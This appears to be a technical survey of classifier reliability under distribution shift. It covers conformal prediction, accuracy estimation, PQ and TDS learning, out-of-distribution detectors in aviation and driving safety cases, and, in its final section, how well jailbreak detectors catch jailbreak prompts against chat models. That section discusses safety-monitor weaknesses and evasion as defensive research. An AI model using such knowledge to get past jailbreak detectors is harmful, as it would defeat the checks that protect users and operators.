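Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled held-out images and wants the set to be right 90% of the time. For each image, the developer computes a score, one minus the softmax value of the correct label, which is high when the network did badly. The 90th smallest score becomes the limit. If the limit is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every label with a softmax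 value of at least 0.3. An image with values of 0.5 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.15 for truck gets the set "dog, cat".

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them all. So it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds for any network, and the images don't have to be independent, as long as every order of the 100 images is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability.

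A developer might want to accept an answer only if the set contains a single label, but the 90% figure does not necessarily hold for those answers. If half the sets contain one label and the other half always include the correct label, up to 20% of the single-label answers can be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method directly bounds the error rate among accepted answers.

People commonly set an OOD detector's threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID inputs. This relies on the same ranking argument, so it limits only false alarms on later ID inputs.

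### Why the bound lapses when the inputs change

Suppose the hospital or factory using the classifier that made no errors in 1,000 accepted inputs buys a new camera. If 2% of the accepted images now have a flaw that always leads to a wrong label, the error rate is at least 2%, about seven times the bound. Had such images been equally common before, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would have been about two in a billion. The sample was therefore excellent evidence about the old images, but the new ones come from a different distribution.

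A weaker bound would hold if somebody could limit the change. If the correct labels stay the same and no kind of accepted input becomes more than ten times as common, errors become at most ten times as common, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. But no such limit exists for inputs that could not occur before, and an attacker can make a rare mistake as common as the system allows.

A developer can also label a random sample of the new inputs and compute a new bound. If the classifier accepts 300 of them and classifies all 300 correctly, its error rate on accepted inputs is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This works for any shift, but labeling takes time and expertise, and the new bound is no longer guaranteed once the inputs shift again.

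### The same data, two error rates

Unlabelled inputs are much easier to obtain than labelled ones, but they are not enough on their own to determine the error rate. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who knows the exact distribution of the training inputs and their labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. They proved that even this developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible labelling rule, p(y|x).

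Suppose two labelling rules both fit everything the developer knows but differ on some inputs. Take a classifier that gives each of those inputs a label that is less likely under the first rule than under the second. Its error rate is higher under the first rule, but the available data are the same under both, so the developer cannot calculate which error rate is correct.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class, p(x|y), look the same as before. Their example uses bell curves, but a medical one with whole numbers makes the same point. Suppose a classifier calls a patient sick if a scan shows a shadow. Among 1,000 patients in the training data there were:

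| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 |

The classifier is wrong about 100 of 1,000 scans, or 10%. At a new hospital, 500 of 1,000 unlabelled scans show a shadow, compared with 180 in the first set.

One explanation is label shift, where the disease has become more common but shadows still appear in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Half the patients must then be sick to produce 500 shadows. The classifier misses 50 sick patients and raises 50 false alarms, so its error rate is still 10%.

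The other explanation is covariate shift. The patients may be older, for example, and have more shadows of every kind. Half of the patients with a shadow are sick, as in the training data, so the classifier is wrong about 250 of the 500. It is also wrong about roughly 6 of the 500 without a shadow, so its error rate is 25.6%. The scans fit both explanations equally well, so only outside knowledge, such as a report of an epidemic, could favour one over the other.

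Garg and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the two error rates differ for every classifier in their example. The rates are equal if the two training classes are equally common and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between them. The main result still holds, because it concerns what a developer can conclude about an arbitrary classifier.

A developer who can justify one of the assumptions can get a usable estimate. Under covariate shift, the developer weights each labelled example by p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is how common inputs like it are now relative to how common they were in the training data. A training patient with a shadow gets a weight of 500/180 = 2.8 and one without a shadow gets 500/820 = 0.6, which gives the same 25.6%. The method requires every new input to be of a kind that could have occurred in the training data, so it gives no estimate for most of the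 inputs that OOD detectors are meant to catch.

### Estimating accuracy with a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), for cases where nobody can verify the assumptions. It needs labelled held-out data from the old distribution and unlabelled data from the new one:

1. Compute a confidence score for each held-out input, such as MSP or the negative entropy of the softmax values.
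2. Choose the threshold so that the share of held-out inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on them.
3. Apply the same threshold to the new inputs. The share below it is the estimated error rate.

For example, if the classifier misclassifies 80 of 1,000 held-out images, ATC sets the threshold just above the 80 lowest scores. If 210 of 1,000 new images score below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 79%. Some low-scoring images may be classified correctly. Perhaps only 50 of the 80 low-scoring held-out images were misclassified, and the other 30 errors had high scores. The estimate is correct as long as the number of correctly classified images below the threshold equals the number of misclassified ones above it, and ATC relies on this balance persisting after the shift.

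They compared ATC with two simpler estimates. One takes the network's average confidence as its accuracy, and the other trains two networks and takes the share of inputs on which they disagree as the error rate. With temperature scaling and entropy as ATC's score, the estimates missed the true accuracy by these average amounts, in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
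|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected or restyled | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are broad and the new data include subtypes missing from training, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. ATC was still the best of the three, but an estimate off by 18 points on average is of little use for a safety decision.

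Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simple model with two features. One feature always determines the class, and the other, like a photograph's background, tends to accompany it. If the shift changes only how often the background matches the class, the old threshold remains correct. But if the strongest values of the reliable feature disappear from the new data, ATC overestimates accuracy. It would also overestimate accuracy on new classes that the network labels confidently, such as the dogs that Li and colleagues' vehicle classifier called trucks.

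A later estimator, GdScore, measures how strongly the new data would change the network's final layer if training continued on them (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*). Since the true labels are unknown, it uses the network's own label when confidence is high and a random label when it is low. An image with a softmax value of 0.98 for its assigned label would barely change the weights, while one with a value of 0.1 would change them much more. A large total change, measured as the length of the gradient, suggests low accuracy.

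Xie and colleagues found that GdScore correlated more strongly with true accuracy than eight earlier methods did on 11 benchmarks. But a score can correlate perfectly with accuracy without giving a percentage. Converting it into one requires labelled datasets with known shifts, and the conversion may not hold for other shifts. Garg and colleagues had tried such a conversion for an estimator based on the drop in average confidence, fitting it on altered images of familiar subgroups of living things and applying it to new subgroups. The conversion reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any such fitting.

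### PQ learning: guarantees for arbitrary inputs

A classifier that may decline to answer can have a guarantee without any limit on how the inputs change. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier and a rule for which inputs to accept, and with probability at least 1 − δ these must satisfy

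share of P inputs rejected + share of Q inputs accepted and mislabelled ≤ ε

This must hold for every P and Q. The correct labels must follow the same rule in both distributions, and that rule must come from a known family, such as "positive between *a* and *b*, negative elsewhere". PQ learning gets around the result of Garg and colleagues by requiring this shared rule and abstaining where the training data don't determine it.

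The definition limits the rejection rate on P because no useful limit holds for every Q. If Q is nothing like P, the learner may have to reject everything. But the rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance, the share of inputs one would have to change to turn P into Q. If an attacker replaces 10% of the inputs, the rejection rate rises by at most 10 percentage points.

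The second term is a share of all Q inputs, not of the accepted ones. If ε is 1% and the system accepts 2% of the new inputs, half of its answers could be wrong. To get the error rate among answers, a developer has to divide the term by coverage, which is easy to measure on unlabelled data.

Intervals on a line show why the unlabelled inputs help. Suppose the labelling rule is "positive between *a* and *b*" and some training inputs are positive. The learner can label everything between the outermost positive training inputs as positive, reject the gap on each side up to the nearest negative training input, and label the rest as negative. It then makes no errors on any test data.

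If all the training inputs are negative, the unknown interval must lie in one of the gaps between them or beyond the outermost ones. The learner can't tell which, so without test data it would have to reject every gap to be safe, which would mean rejecting almost every future input. With 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than ten of them and call everything else negative. Because the interval lies in a single gap, the learner makes at most ten errors, or 1%, wherever the interval is.

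### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to other families of rules with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier *h* from the family that makes no errors on the training inputs.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with *h* on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of all test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
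4. Otherwise stop.

The true labelling rule belongs to the family and agrees with *h* on all the training inputs, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs on which any one candidate disagrees with *h* make up at most a share ε of all test inputs. Since the true rule is a candidate, the accepted inputs that *h* mislabels also make up at most that share. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is therefore defined by a small number of simple classifiers, and it contains no training inputs, so it is unlikely to contain many other inputs from P.

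With *n* labelled training inputs, *n* unlabelled test inputs and a family of VC dimension *d*, the share of P inputs rejected is at most

ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

and the share of Q inputs accepted and mislabelled is at most twice that. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With a million inputs of each kind and 95% confidence, ε* is 1.5%, so at most 3.1% of new inputs are accepted and mislabelled. With 10,000 of each, the two limits are 13% and 26%.

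The main term shrinks like √(*d*/*n*), so halving it takes about four times as much data. When P and Q are the same, ordinary learning has an error of order *d*/*n*, so doubling the data is enough to halve it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families, no algorithm can do better than √(*d*/*n*) when P and Q differ.

### Why an attacker makes test data necessary

An attacker who finds one input that a system accepts and mislabels can send it, or slight variations of it, repeatedly. Each copy looks ordinary alone, so a rule fixed before the attack cannot respond to the repetition, but the unusual concentration of similar inputs is visible in the unlabelled test data. Rejectron's guarantee on a batch of test inputs holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the classifier and the training data, and replaces any number of the test inputs.

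Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the attack on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, and the better one mislabelled only 1.3% of ordinary test images. For each letter, their simulated attacker found one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel. These copies made up half of the test set.

SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that learns what to reject from training data alone, got all the attacker's images wrong. Its error rate was only 0.8% when capital letters replaced the copies. The researchers then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the training images from the test images and rejected images that clearly looked like test images. With a suitable threshold, this method made few errors on both test sets and rejected few ordinary letters. The method is a simplified version of a Rejectron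 variant, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to systems that take a series of actions, such as a self-driving car that imitates human drivers. The learner sees what experts did in one environment, but in the new environment it sees only the situations they encountered. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently. If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the data needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. Checking whole sequences removes this factor.

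### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow a simpler response to a shift. In TDS learning, the learner examines the unlabelled test set and either rejects all of it or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
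- If the test distribution equals the training distribution, it accepts.

Efficient algorithms exist for several families of classification rules, provided that the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution such as a Gaussian. One family is halfspaces, which give a positive label if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The final layer of a two-class network applies such a rule to the features that the earlier layers compute.

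One of their methods compares moments, the averages of features and of their products. If any moment of the test data differs too much from the training distribution's, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. When the moments match, the average squared difference between two polynomials is about the same on both distributions, so the fit carries over to the test data. But the number of moments grows quickly as more features are multiplied together. With 2,048 features, as in a ResNet-50, there are about 2 million products of up to two features and more than 700 billion products of up to four.

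Certifying accuracy on new data can also be much harder than learning from familiar data. For convex regions in *d* dimensions, known algorithms for ordinary learning take roughly 2^√*d* steps, while TDS learning takes at least about 2^*d*. When *d* = 100, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps for ordinary learning and at least 10³⁰ for TDS learning.

The definition lets a learner reject a test set after the slightest change, and the moment test can do so even when the change is too small to matter. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, made the test less sensitive by removing outliers. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test data than on the training distribution, then discards the test inputs where the polynomial takes extreme values, since nearly all of them must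 be outliers. The same procedure gives efficient PQ learners for halfspaces and decision trees, again only for simple training distributions.

### The 2026 equivalence

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that deciding whether to reject a whole test set is no easier than deciding which inputs in it to reject, at least when the training distribution can be anything. An efficient algorithm for either task yields an efficient algorithm for the other.

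Researchers already knew how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner. If the PQ learner rejects only a few test inputs, the TDS learner can accept the whole test set, because the errors and the rejected inputs together make up a small share of it. Otherwise, the TDS learner rejects the set.

The new proof goes in the other direction. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier is accurate on the test distribution, and no input needs to be rejected. If it rejects, its behaviour gives information about how the two distributions differ. Suppose it accepts a set of 100 training inputs with probability 99% but a set of 100 test inputs with probability 49%. Replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time lowers the probability by 50 percentage points over 100 steps, so at least one replacement lowers it by half a point or more. Running the learner with an unknown input in that position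 is therefore a very weak test of whether the input came from the training or the test distribution.

The algorithm uses many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again in each one. It continues until nearly every input is in one of three kinds of region:

- In some regions the TDS learner accepts, and the algorithm uses its classifier.
- Some regions contain almost only test inputs, and the algorithm rejects everything there, which costs few rejections on the training distribution.
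- Others contain almost only training inputs, and the algorithm can give any label there, because few test inputs will be affected.

An earlier result showed that PQ learning is hard even for halfspaces, and the equivalence extends this to TDS learning. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that works with any training distribution would also make it possible to efficiently learn regions bounded by several halfspaces. Researchers have found no efficient algorithm for this even with two halfspaces, and standard cryptographic assumptions rule one out when there are many. An empty margin on both sides of the boundary often makes halfspaces easier to learn, but it probably doesn't help here. These results are conditional and don't contradict the efficient algorithms for Gaussian training data.

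Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently if it can obtain the correct label of any point it selects before it receives the test data. It uses these labels to locate the boundary precisely and accepts only inputs that lie clearly on one side. For photographs, somebody would have to label artificial images, such as one halfway between a dog and a truck, that may have no correct label.

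### The distance from these theorems to deep networks

PQ learning and TDS learning work because the family of possible labelling rules is small, but a deep network can represent an enormous family of rules. Deep networks can usually fit even randomly chosen labels, so for almost any batch of test images, some network would agree with *h* on every training image and disagree with it on nearly every test image. Rejectron would then reject nearly the whole batch in its first round.

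The formula for ε* leads to the same conclusion. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million adjustable weights, and the VC dimension of such a network is generally at least of that order. With *d* = 25 million, limiting rejections to 10% would take more than 500 billion labelled images. Deep networks often do far better on familiar data than their VC dimension suggests, but this gives no guarantee for arbitrary test data.

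Rejectron also needs a procedure that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset. Ordinary network training does not guarantee this. If the search in step 2 misses a classifier that disagrees with *h* on many test inputs, the algorithm stops too early and may accept many wrong labels.

The assumption of a fixed labelling rule from a known family is also demanding. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule in the family mislabels 2% of inputs from each distribution, no algorithm can guarantee that it will both reject less than 5% of P inputs and accept and mislabel less than 5% of Q inputs. An image from a new class has no correct label on the list, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it unless the developer adds a label such as "none of these" and the family contains a rule that uses it correctly.

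Finally, the learner needs a batch of test inputs before it decides which to reject. An online service can review a day's uploads together, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for detecting offensive images, but a self-driving car has to respond to each image as it arrives.

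## How do detectors fare in safety-critical systems and language models?

Some developers want to use deep networks in aircraft and cars, but they cannot yet prove how often a network will be wrong on inputs they have not anticipated. A detector can serve as one safeguard among several. Language models raise a similar problem because users can type anything. In both settings, a useful detector has to catch faults in time without raising more false alarms than the system can tolerate.

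### Where a detector enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a self-driving car, engineers begin with safety requirements for the whole car and derive requirements for each part, such as the network that recognises traffic signs. They also define the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it should work, which might include limits on rainfall. The safety claims hold only inside this domain, so the car needs a way to detect when it has left the domain.

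Hodge and colleagues describe uses for detection at four stages:

- **Specification.** Engineers set the limits of the operating domain, the detection rates they need and the system's response to an alarm.
- **Data management.** Developers run detectors on the training data to find gaps, wrong labels and images that don't belong.
- **Training and verification.** Testers look for parts of the operating domain that the network has not learned. They may then collect more data or narrow the domain.
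- **Operation.** The detector watches for single strange inputs and for slow changes, such as growing plants around a farm robot. An alarm can trigger a fallback, and a lasting change can require retraining and a revised safety case.

Their traffic sign example shows what a detector can miss. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images. The developers' choice of settings may also cause the network to fail to learn a sign that the training data cover well. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but that comparison gives no basis for flagging the well-covered sign.

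A detector can also flag differences that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Such networks often become very uncertain when the ceilings are black, although the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

Much of the evidence that a safety case needs is missing. Most studies measure how unfamiliar inputs affect the network, not the car. Engineers also need to estimate how often and how far a system will depart from its intended conditions. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report its longest possible running time, which matters when a vehicle has to brake. Hodge and colleagues also criticise authors who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious harm.

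### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to monitor inputs. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation, with a check that they match the training distribution. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the network's operating domain.

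In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned to complete the work with a second proposal in 2026, as reported in Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

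These demands are hard to turn into evidence about a particular network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network and its data.

### The runway network's operating domain

Dario and colleagues defined the operating domain of the runway network they tested mainly by six numbers, three for the aircraft's position and three for its angle. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilt sideways by no more than 10 degrees. Satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply these numbers in flight, and a monitor could check them against the fixed limits. Such a check is easier to verify and certify than a detector that learns from data.

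Complete coverage is harder, because dividing each of the six numbers into ten ranges would give a million combinations. Dario and colleagues had 12,212 training images, but only 64% lay inside the domain. After setting some aside for validation, they trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways.

The network was also only slightly more accurate inside the domain. According to the reported figures, it was wrong on 19.6% of the test images that passed the position and angle check, compared with 20.2% of all test images. The check on the network's logits was better at picking out errors. It rejected 10.6% of the images, and the network was wrong on 38% of those.

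The logit check did much worse on damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, but the logit check caught only about one in seventeen of these errors. The noise affects the internal signals that the check relies on. The simple check on brightness, colour and detail rejected every image with this noise. Under the heaviest fog, it caught nearly all the errors but rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on most of them.

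*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a further check to supplement conventional detectors. The check looks inside the network for the features that should determine the answer, as distinct from features of style, and raises an alarm if they are missing.

### Bounds on a detector's own error rate

Under guidance from aviation agencies, the most severe failures may happen at most once in a billion operating hours (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024, *DEM*). To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

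Katz and colleagues propose a monitor that classifies many slightly altered copies of an input and flags the input if too few copies get the same label. They report success rates high enough for aviation on some classes of everyday photographs. However, even a test with no misses on 10,000 images would only support an upper limit of about 0.03% on the chance of a miss per image.

Prashant and Easwaran, in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, set out to bound the rate at which a detector misses OOD inputs. They used images from a driving simulator that showed one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. Rain, dim light and other roads counted as OOD. Their method has three steps:

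1. Train a variational autoencoder on 1,600 of these images, so that it compresses each image into 16 numbers.
2. Measure how densely 200 of the compressed images fill the space around each one, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest density. The detector raises an alarm for any input in a sparser area.
3. Draw random points from the distribution that the autoencoder has learned, count the alarms and compute an upper limit on the alarm rate.

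The detector raised alarms on 4,301 of 100,000 points, or 4.3%. The upper limit on the true alarm rate was 4.6%, with a one-in-a-million chance of being too low. With only five alarms on 100 points, the limit was 41%.

Prashant and Easwaran interpret this limit as a bound on missed OOD inputs, but it doesn't support that reading. The points come from a model of familiar images, so every alarm they cause is a false alarm. Take a detector that accepts everything. It would raise no alarms, and for a sample without alarms their formula is

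limit = 1 − δ^(1/*N*)

where *N* is the number of points and δ the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. With 100,000 points and a δ of one in a million, the limit is 0.014%, yet this detector would miss every image of rain. Their repeated trials compared the number of alarms with the limit, so they too tested only the false alarm rate. The limit also applies to real images only as far as the autoencoder's distribution matches theirs.

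Bounding how often a detector misses requires examples of the inputs it should catch, such as a random sample of the simulator's rain images. The resulting bound wouldn't apply to snow, or to rain that looks different from the simulator's.

### Faults in a simulated lander

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. Its actions affect the inputs it receives next, so a fault may show up as an unexpected result of an action, even if each sensor reading looks normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none.

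They fitted the detectors on 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. For each of nine faults, they then tested 20 flights in which the fault began at step 166. To compute AUROC, they compared scores from the faulty part of each flight with scores from the same steps of a normal flight. They measured delay as the number of steps before the first alarm, and counted 334 steps, the rest of the flight, if no alarm came. The table gives results for six faults:

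| Fault | Highest AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector | AUROC of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Engine control sticks | 91.9% | 45 | 32 | 88.9% |
| Every movement too large | 92.7% | 297 | 27 | 89.9% |
| Movements gradually become too large | 86.9% | 326 | 81 | 79.9% |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 69.7% | 323 | 73 | 53.3% |
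| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | 334 | 146 | 47.0% |

Some detectors caught noisy sensors almost immediately. Late readings were much harder to detect because each reading is normal and only its timing is wrong. To catch 95% of the affected steps, the best detector would also have flagged 85% of normal steps.

For the last four faults, the detector with the highest AUROC predicts the result of each action and measures its prediction error. Its alarms came very late, or never, because its threshold was the largest error on a set of normal flights. Many errors during a fault were larger than usual but still below that threshold. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

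Small faults were also harder to detect than large ones. This detector's AUROC was 92.7% when every movement was 120% too large, but only 60.8% when movements were 15% too large.

The comparison with the same steps of normal flights was essential because one detector's score tends to rise late in a flight even if nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared the faulty part of a flight with its earlier part, this detector had an AUROC of 90.1%. With the fairer comparison, its AUROC dropped to 53.9%.

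The benchmark has covered only one program and one simulated task so far. Mittag and colleagues also added the sensor faults to recordings after the flights, so the program never reacted to the false readings. In a real flight, the program's reactions could change later readings and make the fault easier or harder to detect.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

A developer who trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 can test a detector on held-out images from the same source, but a large language model has no such clear reference for what counts as in-distribution. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text from many sources and then train it further to follow instructions, and few users know what the text included. Hodge and colleagues warn that the training data of large general-purpose models may already include the data that a test treats as OOD.

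Unfamiliarity is also a poor sign of danger. A request for a recipe in the style of a tax form is unusual but harmless, while a dangerous request can use ordinary words. Developers of harmful-prompt detectors therefore choose their own examples of normal prompts, and often of harmful ones too. A threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate on the normal examples will keep that rate in use only if real users write similar prompts.

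### Jailbreak detectors at a fixed false alarm rate

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use signals from inside the model:

- MTK finds the stored harmless and harmful prompts whose activations are closest to those of the new prompt, and tracks how their order changes from layer to layer.
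- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect examines the activations for signals related to refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of labelled prompts.

They ran each detector on four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. They first set the threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then measured the false alarms on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Next they set new thresholds on real users' prompts, for false alarm rates of 5% and 1%, and measured the average share of jailbreaks caught. The ranges cover the four chat models:

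| Detector | False alarms on real prompts, with the 5% threshold from Dolly | Jailbreaks caught, new 5% threshold | Jailbreaks caught, new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40–71% | 19–42% |

Most thresholds set on curated prompts did not carry over to real prompts. With only 200 prompts to set them, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most rates were higher. A second collection of real prompts gave similar results. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts carried over better to the other, though not perfectly.

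The curated threshold had also made the detectors look more capable. With that threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on the chat model Llama-2, but it also raised false alarms on 23.6% of real prompts. With the new threshold, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 57%. Most users send harmless prompts, so an operator may need a false-alarm rate well below 5%. At 1%, no detector in the table caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average on any of the models.

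These low rates can coexist with a high AUROC because AUROC also covers thresholds that produce far more false alarms than an operator would accept. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 96.2% but caught only 17% of jailbreaks at the 1% threshold. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, loosening the threshold so that false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6% of harmless prompts increased the share of jailbreaks MTK caught from 11% to 100%, because their scores were clustered mostly just below the stricter threshold.

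MTK's performance also depends on which examples it stores. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling a family of attacks that it nearly always missed on Llama-3. On that model, MTK then caught all of that family, up from 0.2%, but its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made detection of the targeted family worse and cut the average on the others from 47% to under 10%. A developer cannot assume that adding examples of a missed attack will improve the detector overall.

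The four chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The jailbreaks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, and an attacker who knew the detector could probably evade it more often. The rates also measure how many prompts were caught rather than how much harm was prevented. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm.
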